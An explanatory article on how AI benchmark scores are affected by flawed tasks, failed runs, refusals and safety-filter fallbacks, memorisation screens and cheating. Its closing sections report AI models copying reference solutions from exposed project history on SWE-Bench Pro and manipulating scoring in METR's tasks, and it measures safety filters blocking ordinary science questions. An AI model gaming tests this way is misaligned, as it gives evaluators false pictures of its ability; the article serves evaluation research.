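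The 2024 estimate came from an earlier version of the benchmark, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same problems. But that difference is unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 42%, and the first reviewers probably missed most of the errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", and small errors are hard to spot in a problem that takes a specialist days to solve. By 2026, AI models could solve many of these problems, which gave reviewers a second answer to compare with the stored one.

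The corrections had a large effect on scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 on version 1. For version 2, The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, lists the same model at 82.5% and 58.5%. On Tiers 1–3, the model went from solving about 145 of 290 private problems to 235 of 285. The gain of 90 is smaller than the number of problems corrected in those tiers, so the corrections could account for all of it, although results also vary from run to run. According to Epoch AI, scores rose for all models, but the models ranked in a similar order.

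The errors had also affected a forecast. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined many runs by different models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It estimated that even running all those models repeatedly would not get past 70%. The audit later found that only 58% of the problems in version 1 were sound. The 57% and 58% figures may be close partly by chance, but errors in the benchmark probably caused much of the apparent ceiling. By June 2026, Epoch AI was reporting a score of 87% for Claude Fable 5 on Tiers 1–3 of version 2.

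### Auditing every task with an AI model

An auditor who can afford to check every task doesn't have to start with the failures. Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit to check whole benchmarks. One AI agent downloads the benchmark and organises the files for each task. Another, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads the instructions, reference answer and tests, then reports any faults with evidence and suggests a fix. The auditing agent sees only the task's own files in static mode, and also sees records of agents attempting the task in trajectory mode. A static audit costs about $0.60 per task, or about $300 for a 500-task benchmark.

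In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported static audits of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They took the benchmarks from the release reports of five recent models and from NeurIPS 2025 papers. The audits found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and most common in medicine (41.5%) and in safety and alignment (42.2%).

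Safety tasks often have open-ended answers, which require more complicated grading, and about half of their faults were in the grading. The rate also varies so much between safety benchmarks that 42.2% is a poor estimate for any particular one. The auditor found major faults in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench but in only 6 of 200 in SAGE-Eval.

Wang and colleagues checked by hand 56 of the major faults the auditor had flagged. They fully confirmed 73%, or 91% if partial matches count. This sample came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none in the safety group, so it gives no direct evidence about the 42.2% figure. They also fully confirmed 92% of 25 major faults that the auditor had flagged in SWE-bench Verified using trajectory mode.

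The auditor also misses real faults. The Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers had independently fixed 21 faults of the type it looks for. In trajectory mode, it fully matched 14 of them. In static mode, it found major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whereas OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 they reviewed. For SWE-Bench Pro, it found 85 tasks with major faults, compared with 200 and 249 in OpenAI's two reviews. The overall figure of 25.7% includes false alarms and leaves out some real faults, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

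Wang and colleagues also recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks that the trajectory audit had flagged. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading system's score changed as follows:

| Tasks removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Those with major faults | 84.1% |
| Those with major or minor faults | 90.8% |

The top three systems kept their places either way. Lower in the ranking, removing both groups of tasks moved one system up eight places and another down eight, although their original scores were only two points apart. When Wang and colleagues removed only the tasks with major faults, most systems moved by no more than two places.

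An AI auditor that can see which attempts failed might flag tasks just because the agent failed them. Wang and colleagues tested for this and found that the auditor also flagged many tasks that the agent had passed. On most of the benchmarks they compared, the auditor flagged at least about as many passed tasks in trajectory mode, where it can see the results, as in static mode, where it cannot. This is decent evidence that the auditor was not just relying on the score.

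But average scores rose on all five recalculated leaderboards, so the models must have done worse on the flagged tasks than on the rest. Either the tests were unfair or the auditor mistook hard tasks for unfair ones. For major faults on SWE-bench Verified, the hand check makes unfair tests the better explanation. The evidence for minor faults is weaker. They account for more than half of the leading system's gain, but Wang and colleagues fully confirmed only 63% of the 30 minor faults they checked, all from static audits. The 84.1% is therefore more trustworthy than the 90.8%.

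### Repair or removal

Removing a flawed question takes little work, because the evaluator can recalculate the scores from stored results. But the benchmark then covers less, and it may lose its hardest or most unusual material. Correcting the question keeps it in the benchmark, but old results on it may no longer be usable.

How much work a repair takes depends on where the error is. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two repairs from January 2026. In one problem, the error was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded the existing answers and found that five model configurations had solved the problem. In the other, the error was in the question itself, so models had to answer a corrected version. Epoch AI reran only the models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved the corrected problem.

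Rerunning only the models above the cut-off saved money, and weak models would probably have failed anyway. But a model below the cut-off could not gain from the correction, and each Tier 4 problem was worth about two percentage points. When maintainers rerun only some models, readers need to know which ones.

Leaving a faulty question in place disturbs old comparisons least, but each new score then includes a known error. This may be reasonable for a few weeks during a review, as with Epoch AI's notice in May. It works less well permanently, because people often quote a score without the warning.

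### Scores from different versions

A benchmark usually keeps its name after a correction, so scores from different versions can look comparable when they aren't. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath version 2, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on version 1, a gap of 37 points. On version 2, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 82.5%, so the gap is less than five points.

A benchmark's version can also change while its questions stay the same. In November 2025, Epoch AI allowed models ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) on FrontierMath because more models were reaching the old limit. It gave the benchmark a new version number and reran a selection of recent, high-performing models. An older model's lower score could therefore reflect the old token limit as well as weaker mathematical ability.

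Scores are safest to compare when the evaluator has run the models on the same version of the benchmark with the same settings. This may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn an older model. The evaluator can then compare models on only the unchanged items, if the settings match and the item-by-item results still exist. For FrontierMath, that would leave 203 of the original 350 problems.

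## Failed runs, refusals and blocked requests

Two evaluators can run the same version of a benchmark with the same settings and still calculate their scores over different numbers of items, because some items never produce an answer to grade. A server fails, an agent runs out of time, or a safety filter blocks the question before it reaches the model. The evaluator can count the item as a failure, leave it out or run it again.

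### Why answers go missing

The best choice depends on what went wrong:

| Cause | Count as failure | Exclude | Retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken environment | Penalises the model for the evaluator's fault | Reasonable if the same items go for every model | Useless until somebody repairs the fault |
| Timeout | Fair if speed is part of the test | Removes slow items, which are often the hard ones | Gives the model extra time |
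| Token limit | Fair if every model has the same limit | Removes the longest attempts | Needs a higher limit, which changes the test |
| API error (a fault in the connection to the model) | Penalises the model for its provider's fault | Harmless if the errors are random | Usually the best choice |
| Unreadable output | Fair if the prompt specified the format | Rewards a model for ignoring the format | Gives a second chance that other models didn't get |
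| Refusal | Measures what users get, not what the model knows | Keeps only the questions the model accepts | May work, because a model can refuse once and answer the next time |
| Safety filter | As for a refusal | Can remove most of a subject | Likely to fail again unless another model takes over |

An evaluator who sees only an empty reply could easily blame the model, even if the provider hosting it caused the failure. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how Epoch AI ran the same open models through different providers. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others. The causes of such differences included rate limits, empty or cut-off replies, and token limits lower than the provider advertised.

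Retrying can also raise a score, although it looks like the fairest option. Suppose an agent solves a task in half of its attempts, gives a wrong answer in a quarter, and crashes in a quarter because of its own mistakes. Its success rate is 50% if crashes count as failures, but two-thirds if the evaluator retries until the agent finishes without crashing, because the retries replace only failed attempts.

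When a model reaches a limit, the evaluator can also grade the model's unfinished work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a limit of 2 million tokens of new reading and writing per task, with a separate limit for text the model rereads. A model that passes either limit has to submit its code as it stands, and is graded on whether that code passes the tests. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as when a model gets stuck in a loop.

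### What evaluation software does by default

Evaluators who don't choose how to handle failed runs, refusals and blocked requests get their software's default. Inspect, an evaluation package from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has different defaults for different problems.

According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, the first error stops an entire Inspect run by default. Inspect keeps the finished items, and the evaluator can then rerun the rest. Evaluators can instead let the run continue by setting a tolerance, such as errors on up to 10% of items. Inspect then leaves the failed items unscored and shows a warning, so the score on a 100-item benchmark could be based on only 90 items. Evaluators can also turn on automatic retries, but UK AISI advises them to check afterwards whether the retried items have noticeably different results.

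UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* uses a four-item example to show how failures affect the denominator. The model gets one item right and one wrong, the scoring program crashes on the third, and a model grader gives an unreadable verdict on the fourth. If the run continues after the crash, Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, or one out of two. If the agent had instead crashed on the third item, and the evaluator had chosen to score crashed attempts, that item could count as wrong, making the accuracy 33%, or one out of three.

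An answer that ignores the required format counts as wrong, but an item is excluded from the denominator if the model grader's verdict is unreadable. This is fair to the model under test as long as the grader doesn't fail mostly on one kind of answer. Reaching a time or token limit isn't an error in Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*.

Inspect's summary counts can hide some missing verdicts. If a model answers an item twice, and the grader marks one answer correct but gives no usable verdict on the other, Inspect by default averages the item in as fully correct and doesn't add it to the count of unscored items. The record of each attempt still shows the missing verdict, but someone reading only the summary wouldn't know to look for it.

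By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary answer, which usually scores zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that this score looks the same as one for failing the task. Evaluators can make Inspect treat refusals as errors instead, but the first refusal will then end the run unless they also change the error settings.

LangChain, which makes software for building and testing AI applications, documents another approach. The evaluator runs every example without logging the runs that hit errors, then finds the missing examples and reruns only those. If the evaluator skips the rerun, the score covers only the examples that ran without errors.

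### SWE-bench Verified on fewer than 500 tasks

OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch AI uses 484, leaving out 16 that don't run reliably on its machines, for example because they need incompatible software versions or because their tests need network access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating. Exclusions like these aren't always necessary, since Anthropic repaired its problem tasks and used all 500 for later models.

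Epoch AI checked how its exclusions would affect GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard, which was 59.9% for all 500 tasks. Without the 16 excluded tasks, it would have been 59.8%. This means GPT-5 mini had solved about ten of the 16, a success rate close to its rate on the rest. Models on the leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so most of the tasks that fail on Epoch AI's machines are solvable elsewhere.

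This is reassuring, but another model might do worse on those 16 tasks. In Epoch AI's worst case, a model passes all 484 remaining tasks but would fail the other 16. It would score 100% on the subset and 96.8% on the full benchmark, a difference of 3.2 percentage points.

The same reasoning gives limits for any score. Let S be the score on the items counted, and m the share of all items that are missing. The known successes make up (1 − m)S of the full set. The lowest possible full score assumes that the model would have failed every missing item, and the highest assumes that it would have passed them all:

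(1 − m)S ≤ full score ≤ (1 − m)S + m

For a model that scored 74.9% on each of the three subsets, the limits would be:

| Tasks counted | Share missing | Possible score on all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 477 | 4.6% | 71.5% to 76.1% |
| 484 | 3.2% | 72.5% to 75.7% |
| 489 | 2.2% | 73.3% to 75.5% |

The range of possible full scores is always as wide as the share of tasks missing, but the reported score isn't in the middle. With 477 of 500 tasks scored, the full score could be 3.4 points lower than 74.9% but only 1.2 points higher, because failing all the missing tasks would change a score above 50% more than passing them all would. If a rival scored 74% on all 500 tasks, we couldn't tell which model was better.

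Anyone who knows the score and the two task counts can work out these limits without making assumptions about the missing items. The limits are most useful when few items are missing. If 40% are missing, the range is 40 points wide, and the evaluator needs to know why they are missing.

### When missing answers bias a score

Statisticians call answers "missing completely at random" when the reason they're missing is unrelated to the question or the answer, as when a network fails for ten minutes. Excluding those items makes the score less precise but doesn't raise or lower it on average.

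"Missing at random" is a confusing name for a weaker condition. The chance that an answer is missing can depend on something the evaluator knows, such as the question's subject, but within each subject it can't depend on whether the model would have been right.

Suppose a test has 50 physics questions and 50 biology questions. A model answers all the physics questions and gets 40 right. A filter blocks 40 of the biology questions, and the model gets five of the other ten right. Leaving out the blocked questions gives 45 out of 60, or 75%, which is too high because most of the remaining questions are in the model's stronger subject. If the blocked biology questions are no harder than the others, the evaluator can correct for this by averaging the two subjects' scores, 80% and 50%, which gives 65%.

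If the filter blocks mainly the advanced biology questions, even 65% is probably too high. The answers are then "missing not at random", meaning that whether an answer is missing depends on whether it would have been right, even after allowing for everything the evaluator knows. Timeouts often have the same problem, because an agent that can't find a solution tends to keep working until time runs out. The evaluator can't correct for this from the stored results alone, and has to either get the missing answers or show how the score changes under different assumptions about them.

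### How evaluators handled Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that screened requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic said a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer some of these requests instead. This happened automatically in Anthropic's own apps, but developers and evaluators using the API got a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback.

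Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on and published a single blended score. Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks in the overall index and 9% of Humanity's Last Exam. The blended score on that exam was 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. Counting the 9% as failures would lower the score by at most 9 points. If Opus 4.8 did as well on those questions as on the whole exam, the score would drop by about 4 points and Fable 5 would still be ahead.

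Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also reports scores with the fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted refusals as failures. This lowered Fable 5's overall index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th on that benchmark.

If both GPQA scores come from the same runs, they also give a rough count of Fable 5's refusals. Its score of 55.56% is 110 of the 198 questions, and the fallback added about 75 correct answers. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 75 questions and at most 88, the number it didn't answer correctly. It was right on at least 89% of the questions it did answer, so refusals lowered its score much more than mistakes did.

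Vals AI gave more detail about the next version in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It published the number of tasks on which a fallback model helped, which makes it possible to calculate the score without them:

| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback | Fallback counted as normal | Fallback counted as failure | Fallback tasks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
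| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, the highest score is almost four times the lowest. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, but only 32 of the 195 it did with fallback help. The filters may have caught harder tasks, or the fallback models may have been weaker. An evaluator would have to compare the models on the same tasks to separate these explanations.

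*Agents' Last Exam* is a set of long professional tasks that agents carry out on a virtual computer and a program scores (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators searched the logs for tasks on which Opus 4.8, the fallback model, had taken over from Fable 5 partway through. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0% overall.

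The article also gives a refusal rate of about 35%, which doesn't fit these pass rates. If Opus 4.8 had taken over on 35% of the tasks, the overall pass rate would be about 21%. An overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that it took over on closer to 15% of them, so the 35% may come from a different count.

When a second model takes over partway through a task, the result is hard to score because both models contributed to it. Such takeovers aren't rare. LatchBio, which tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of refusals came after the model had started work. In a typical case, it had already run four commands. An evaluator can't always identify the affected tasks from the prompts.

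ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, at first declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because of a conflict over data retention. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, while ARC Prize requires companies to keep no data from its private tests. Fable 5 was therefore missing from the leaderboard for a reason unrelated to its performance. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists it at 98.5% on the first ARC-AGI test and 89.2% on the second.

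Tessl, a software company, excluded refusals when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 led by 92.9 to 92.0 on the 917 tasks both models completed, but it refused another 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished. If those refusals count as zero, Fable 5's average falls to 90.3, which would put it behind Opus 4.8 if Opus 4.8 did about as well on those 26 tasks as on the rest.

### Measuring ability or what users receive

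In a safety test, a refusal may be the right answer. In a test of knowledge or skill, there are two reasonable views.

An evaluation of what a model can do shouldn't treat a refusal as a lack of knowledge. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release publicly. A score of 55.56% on GPQA Diamond would be a poor guide to what that model knows about science, and a government that relied on it to assess the model's dangers could badly underestimate them.

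By contrast, someone choosing a model for a biology company needs a score measured with the filters on, because they can't use knowledge that the filters block. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* likewise argues that evaluators should report what developers can count on in practice.

How well the score with the fallback measures what users receive depends on how they use the model. For questions like those in GPQA Diamond, the more relevant figure is 93.18% in Anthropic's apps, where the switch is automatic, and 55.56% for a developer who hasn't enabled the fallback. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter the filters. According to Artificial Analysis, Anthropic said the filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, whereas Fable 5 refused at least 38% of the GPQA questions.

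The fallback score also combines results from two models. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 scores 84–93% and Opus 4.8 scores 79–88% on the coding benchmark ProgramBench, where Fable 5's filters block the tasks. If those tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, the score listed for Fable 5 would be Opus 4.8's.

Anthropic can also change the filters without changing the model's name. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 in July 2026, Mercor, a benchmark company, reran its coding test. The score had fallen from 69.67% to 50.33% on the half of the test that involves diagnosing faults from a system's records, but by only two points on the other half. Mercor attributed the lost points to the added safeguards, so a score that includes refusals needs a date as well as a model name.

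Answering both questions takes more than one number. The most useful report for Fable 5 would give the share of requests the model refused, its accuracy on the rest, and the score with the fallback. Readers could then work out the figure that matters to them.

### Scoring only the questions every model answered

Another option is to compare models only on questions that all of them answered. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) tried this on 236 open-ended questions about language and literature. Human experts graded the answers from 17 models. Of the 4,012 answers, 41 were blank and scored zero.

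The main comparison used 222 of the questions, and every model had answered 187 of those. The top three models scored as follows:

| Model | All 222 questions | 187 questions every model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9% | 59.9% |

Removing every question that any model left blank changed no model's score by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight kept their places. But this method can discard a lot of data. About 1% of the answers were blank, yet removing the affected questions cut the set by 16%. More than half of the blanks came from one very weak model, a version of Mistral's Ministral that had not been trained to follow instructions. Gemini left nothing blank, but its score fell because the removed questions included some it had answered well.

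The choice mattered much more in a second run, in which the models answered reworded versions of the questions and GPT-5.6 Sol graded them. Ministral 3 14B Reasoning failed to give a readable answer to 757 of 2,131 prompts, or 35.5%. Foster and colleagues compared it with its sister model, Ministral 3 14B Instruct:

| Model | Missing answers count as zero (222 questions) | Missing answers excluded (199 questions) |
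|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19.3% | 29.8% |
| Instruct | 27.9% | 28.3% |

The Instruct model leads by 8.6 points under one rule and trails by 1.5 under the other. So many answers are missing that the Reasoning model's full score could be anywhere from 19% to roughly 55%, so the worst-case limits don't show which model scores higher.

The first run offers better evidence because neither model returned any blank answers. Human graders put Instruct ahead by 34.9% to 29.7% in that run, which suggests counting the missing answers as zero exaggerated Instruct's lead, but excluding them made the Reasoning model look too good. This isn't conclusive because the two runs used different graders and wordings. The Reasoning model also ran with a higher randomness setting in the first run, so rerunning the failed prompts at that setting might have recovered some of the missing answers.

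It's also risky to assume that filters affect only certain subjects. In the second run, they blocked 47 of Fable 5's answers to questions about language and literature. An evaluator who adjusted only for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would have missed all 47.

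## Setting aside answers that may be memorised or obtained by cheating

A model can also give a correct answer without having worked it out. The answer may have been in its training data, which researchers call contamination, or the model may have found it during the test, either online or in files the evaluator left accessible. Such answers pass the grader, so the evaluator has to decide whether to count them.

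Developers first try to keep benchmark material out of the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes three filters. Anthropic dropped documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a benchmark, and documents containing a canary string, a marker that benchmark makers add so developers can find and exclude their material.

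Rephrased questions and model-written answers still got through. On a question from AIME, a US mathematics competition, Opus 4.5 made a mistake in its working and ended by adding 27,903 and 32,768. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the question.

### How a memorisation screen works

After the test, evaluators can check the model's answers for anything the filters missed. This works best when a question has many acceptable answers, because a close match with the reference solution is then unlikely to be a coincidence. On a multiple-choice test, a match is not evidence of memorisation.

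Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a screen for three coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. It covered Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and a Sonnet model, which Anthropic calls Sonnet 4.5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4.6 elsewhere. The screen works as follows:

1. An auditor, itself a Claude model, compares each repair with the reference solution and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the tested model memorised it. Copied code counts as evidence if there were other ways to write it, and so do distinctive comments. Anthropic tells the auditor to discount overlap that any competent programmer would produce.
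2. A simpler check looks for comments that match the reference solution word for word.
3. Anthropic chooses a threshold and flags a problem if any attempt by any of the models exceeds it.
4. It drops the flagged problems for every model and recomputes the scores.

A lower threshold catches more memorised answers but also discards more answers that weren't memorised. Anthropic chose 0.7 as its main threshold to catch most memorised answers, accepting some false alarms. This removed 8–15% of each benchmark. Anthropic also recomputed the scores across the full range of thresholds, so its conclusion doesn't depend on that choice. At the strictest settings, fewer than about 30 problems remain, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points and the scores become too noisy to use.

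### What the screen did to Mythos Preview's lead

At the 0.7 threshold, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Subtracting 3.5 from each original lead gives the smallest lead that could remain:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Original lead | Smallest possible lead after the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
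| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement. That is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro, where 3.5 points is about a seventh of the lead, but less so for Multilingual, where it would be more than a third. The Multilingual analysis also covers only 297 of the benchmark's 300 problems, and Anthropic doesn't explain why the other three are missing.

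When Anthropic put the flagged problems back, Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same, but the older models' scores fell because they had done worse on the flagged problems than on the rest. As Anthropic points out, this could mean Mythos Preview had memorised some hard problems that the older models couldn't solve. But Mythos Preview may also have solved some of them itself, in which case excluding them understates its lead. In one run, it derived, built and tested its own solution, then finished with a patch that contained the exact helper functions from the reference solution.

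The screen can also miss memorisation, since a model that remembers the idea behind a repair can write it in different code. Anthropic gives no error rates for its auditor. It does report similar gains on private benchmarks that were never in any training data. This is useful supporting evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

The published analysis compares only Claude models, and Anthropic took GPT-5.4's score of 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro from published results. Even so, Mythos Preview would lead GPT-5.4 in the worst case. If the screen removed 15% of the problems, and Mythos Preview had passed all of them while GPT-5.4 had failed them all, Mythos Preview would score 73.9% on the remaining problems and GPT-5.4 would score 67.9%.

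### Why every model should lose the same problems

Suppose models A and B are equally capable. On a test of 100 problems, both can solve the same 80, but A has also memorised the answers to ten of the other 20. A perfect screen flags those ten:

| Treatment of the ten problems | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 90 of 100 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Remove them for A only | 80 of 90 (88.9%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
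| Remove them for both models | 80 of 90 (88.9%) | 80 of 90 (88.9%) |
| Count them as failures for A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Removing the ten hard problems for A alone gives A an easier test, because B still has to attempt them. Removing every problem flagged for either model (the union of the flagged problems) gives both models the same test.

Counting the ten as failures also gives a tie here, but only because A couldn't have solved them. If A had instead memorised ten of the 80 problems it could solve, this rule would put it ten points behind B. Removing the ten for both would still give a tie.

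Another reason Anthropic gives for using the union is that it is conservative against Mythos Preview, because it also removes problems that the older models may have memorised. This can lower Mythos Preview's own score, but it doesn't usually make the test of its lead stricter. If Opus 4.6 memorised a problem and passes it every time, removing that problem takes a success away from Opus 4.6 and can only widen Mythos Preview's lead.

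The union increases the number of false alarms, as did OpenAI's rule that one reviewer's flag was enough to remove a task. If three models each attempt a problem five times, the auditor has 15 chances to flag it. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per attempt and independent errors, the auditor would wrongly remove 14% of sound problems (1 − 0.99¹⁵).

The false alarms are likely to occur on problems with a single natural solution. If a bug can be fixed by adding one obvious line, every good programmer will write nearly the same fix, and it will match the reference. An auditor that doesn't allow for this removes easy problems that all the models solved, which lowers every score. Most of the problems flagged in the Mythos Preview analysis can't be of this kind, because removing them raised the older models' scores.

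### Benchmarks that are hard to screen

Memorisation is hard to detect when answers are short, because an auditor has little text to compare. CharXiv Reasoning asks questions about charts from scientific papers, and Anthropic found most of its question-and-answer pairs in the training data. Anthropic rewrote 100 questions so that the answers changed, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions. Memorisation should have made their scores lower on these versions, so Anthropic kept the benchmark. However, if the new questions were slightly easier, that could have hidden a small effect of memorisation.

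For MMMU-Pro, another test that uses images, Anthropic found a large fraction of the images in the training data but could write equivalent versions of only a few questions, so it left the whole benchmark out of the card. OpenAI likewise gave contamination as a reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified.

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure information online. To see how many answers Mythos Preview might already know, Anthropic ran it without search tools or extended reasoning, and it got 24.0% right. Some of its responses were long and showed real deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy among short responses a better upper limit on memorisation. It left the main score of 86.9% unchanged. Subtracting 15.1 points would have been too harsh, because a model that remembers an answer can also find it by searching.

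Newer questions avoid much of this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses only the 49 problems that ArXivMath, a test of research-level mathematics, released in June 2026, the month after the model's knowledge ends. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on the same problems. With so few problems, though, each is worth about two percentage points.

### How to score a run that found the answer

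An evaluator who catches a model copying an answer during a test can count the run as a success, exclude it or count it as a failure. Suppose a model passes 64 of 100 runs, but copied the answer in 12 of them:

| Treatment of the 12 runs | Passes | Runs counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 64 | 100 | 64% |
| Exclude | 52 | 88 | 59.1% |
| Count as failures | 52 | 100 | 52% |

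The 52% counts only problems the model solved by the intended route, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the 12 problems itself. Excluding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those problems as on the others, which overstates its ability if it looks for answers mainly when it is stuck. Blocking the shortcut and rerunning the 12 problems would give a better estimate.

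When a Claude model takes Humanity's Last Exam with web access, Anthropic blocks known pages about the exam. Another Claude model then reads the record of each run and flags any that seem to have retrieved answers from such pages, and Anthropic counts confirmed cases as wrong. This is stricter than its treatment of memorised coding problems, which it drops for every model. The difference is reasonable, because a run's record can show that the model retrieved an answer, whereas a memorisation screen only estimates the probability that the model memorised one.

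In May 2026, Datacurve reported that the test environments for SWE-Bench Pro contained each project's full version history, including the reference solution. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve labelled more than 12% of the runs it reviewed from both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 as cheating. This fault is separate from the flawed tests OpenAI found in the same benchmark.

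The conference AI Engineer (2026) gives higher figures in its summary of Datacurve's talk: 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. The summary describes these as attempts to use the history and doesn't give exact denominators, so they may instead be shares of successful runs. If 12% of all runs passed by copying, and the models passed 53.4% and 64.3% overall, copied answers would make up about 22% of Opus 4.6's passes and 19% of Opus 4.7's.

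The scoring rule would therefore change Claude models' scores a lot and GPT models' scores hardly at all. Anthropic reported 64.3% for Opus 4.7, ahead of GPT-5.5's 58.6%. Subtracting 12 points would put Opus 4.7 behind. But Datacurve's runs don't show how often this happened in Anthropic's own tests, which may have used a different setup.

Checking only the finished repair for memorisation doesn't show whether the model remembered the solution or copied it from the project's history. Removing the solution before the test is better. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all history later than the reported fault. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the history until scoring and blocking access to GitHub, which hosts the projects. It warns that these fixes may be incomplete and that the benchmark's official environments may still expose solutions.

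METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has also looked for shortcuts in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that METR's staff manually inspected runs with unusually high scores. This is an efficient way to find the shortcuts that distort results most, but it can miss those that lead to ordinary scores.

METR also estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Its standard rule counts runs in which the model manipulates the scoring as failures. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon is about 5.7 hours under this rule, but about 13 hours if those runs count as successes. Opus 4.6's is about 12 hours under the standard rule, so it should be compared with GPT-5.4's 5.7 hours rather than its 13. METR's rule makes sense for measuring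 what a model achieves without cheating. Someone assessing what GPT-5.4 might be capable of should see both figures, because it might have completed some of the tasks properly if it had been unable to manipulate the scoring.

### What the 2026 system cards disclose

Anthropic's later cards give much less information about memorisation than the one for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for the screen. Anthropic did the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. The SWE-bench sections of the five cards compare as follows:

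| Model | Date of card | Memorisation screen | Problems removed | Scores without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Full description | 8–15% at the main threshold | Chart covering every threshold |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | Reference to the April card | Not given | Not given |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Reference to the April card | Not given | Not given |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | Reference to the April card | Not given | Not given |
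| Opus 5 | 24 July | Not mentioned | Not given | Not given |

A reference to the April card explains the method but can't give the result for a new model, which may have memorised different problems. Anthropic also changed how it described SWE-Bench Pro in the cards. In April and May, it said the benchmark had no public leakage of the reference solutions, but from June it described the leakage as "reduced".

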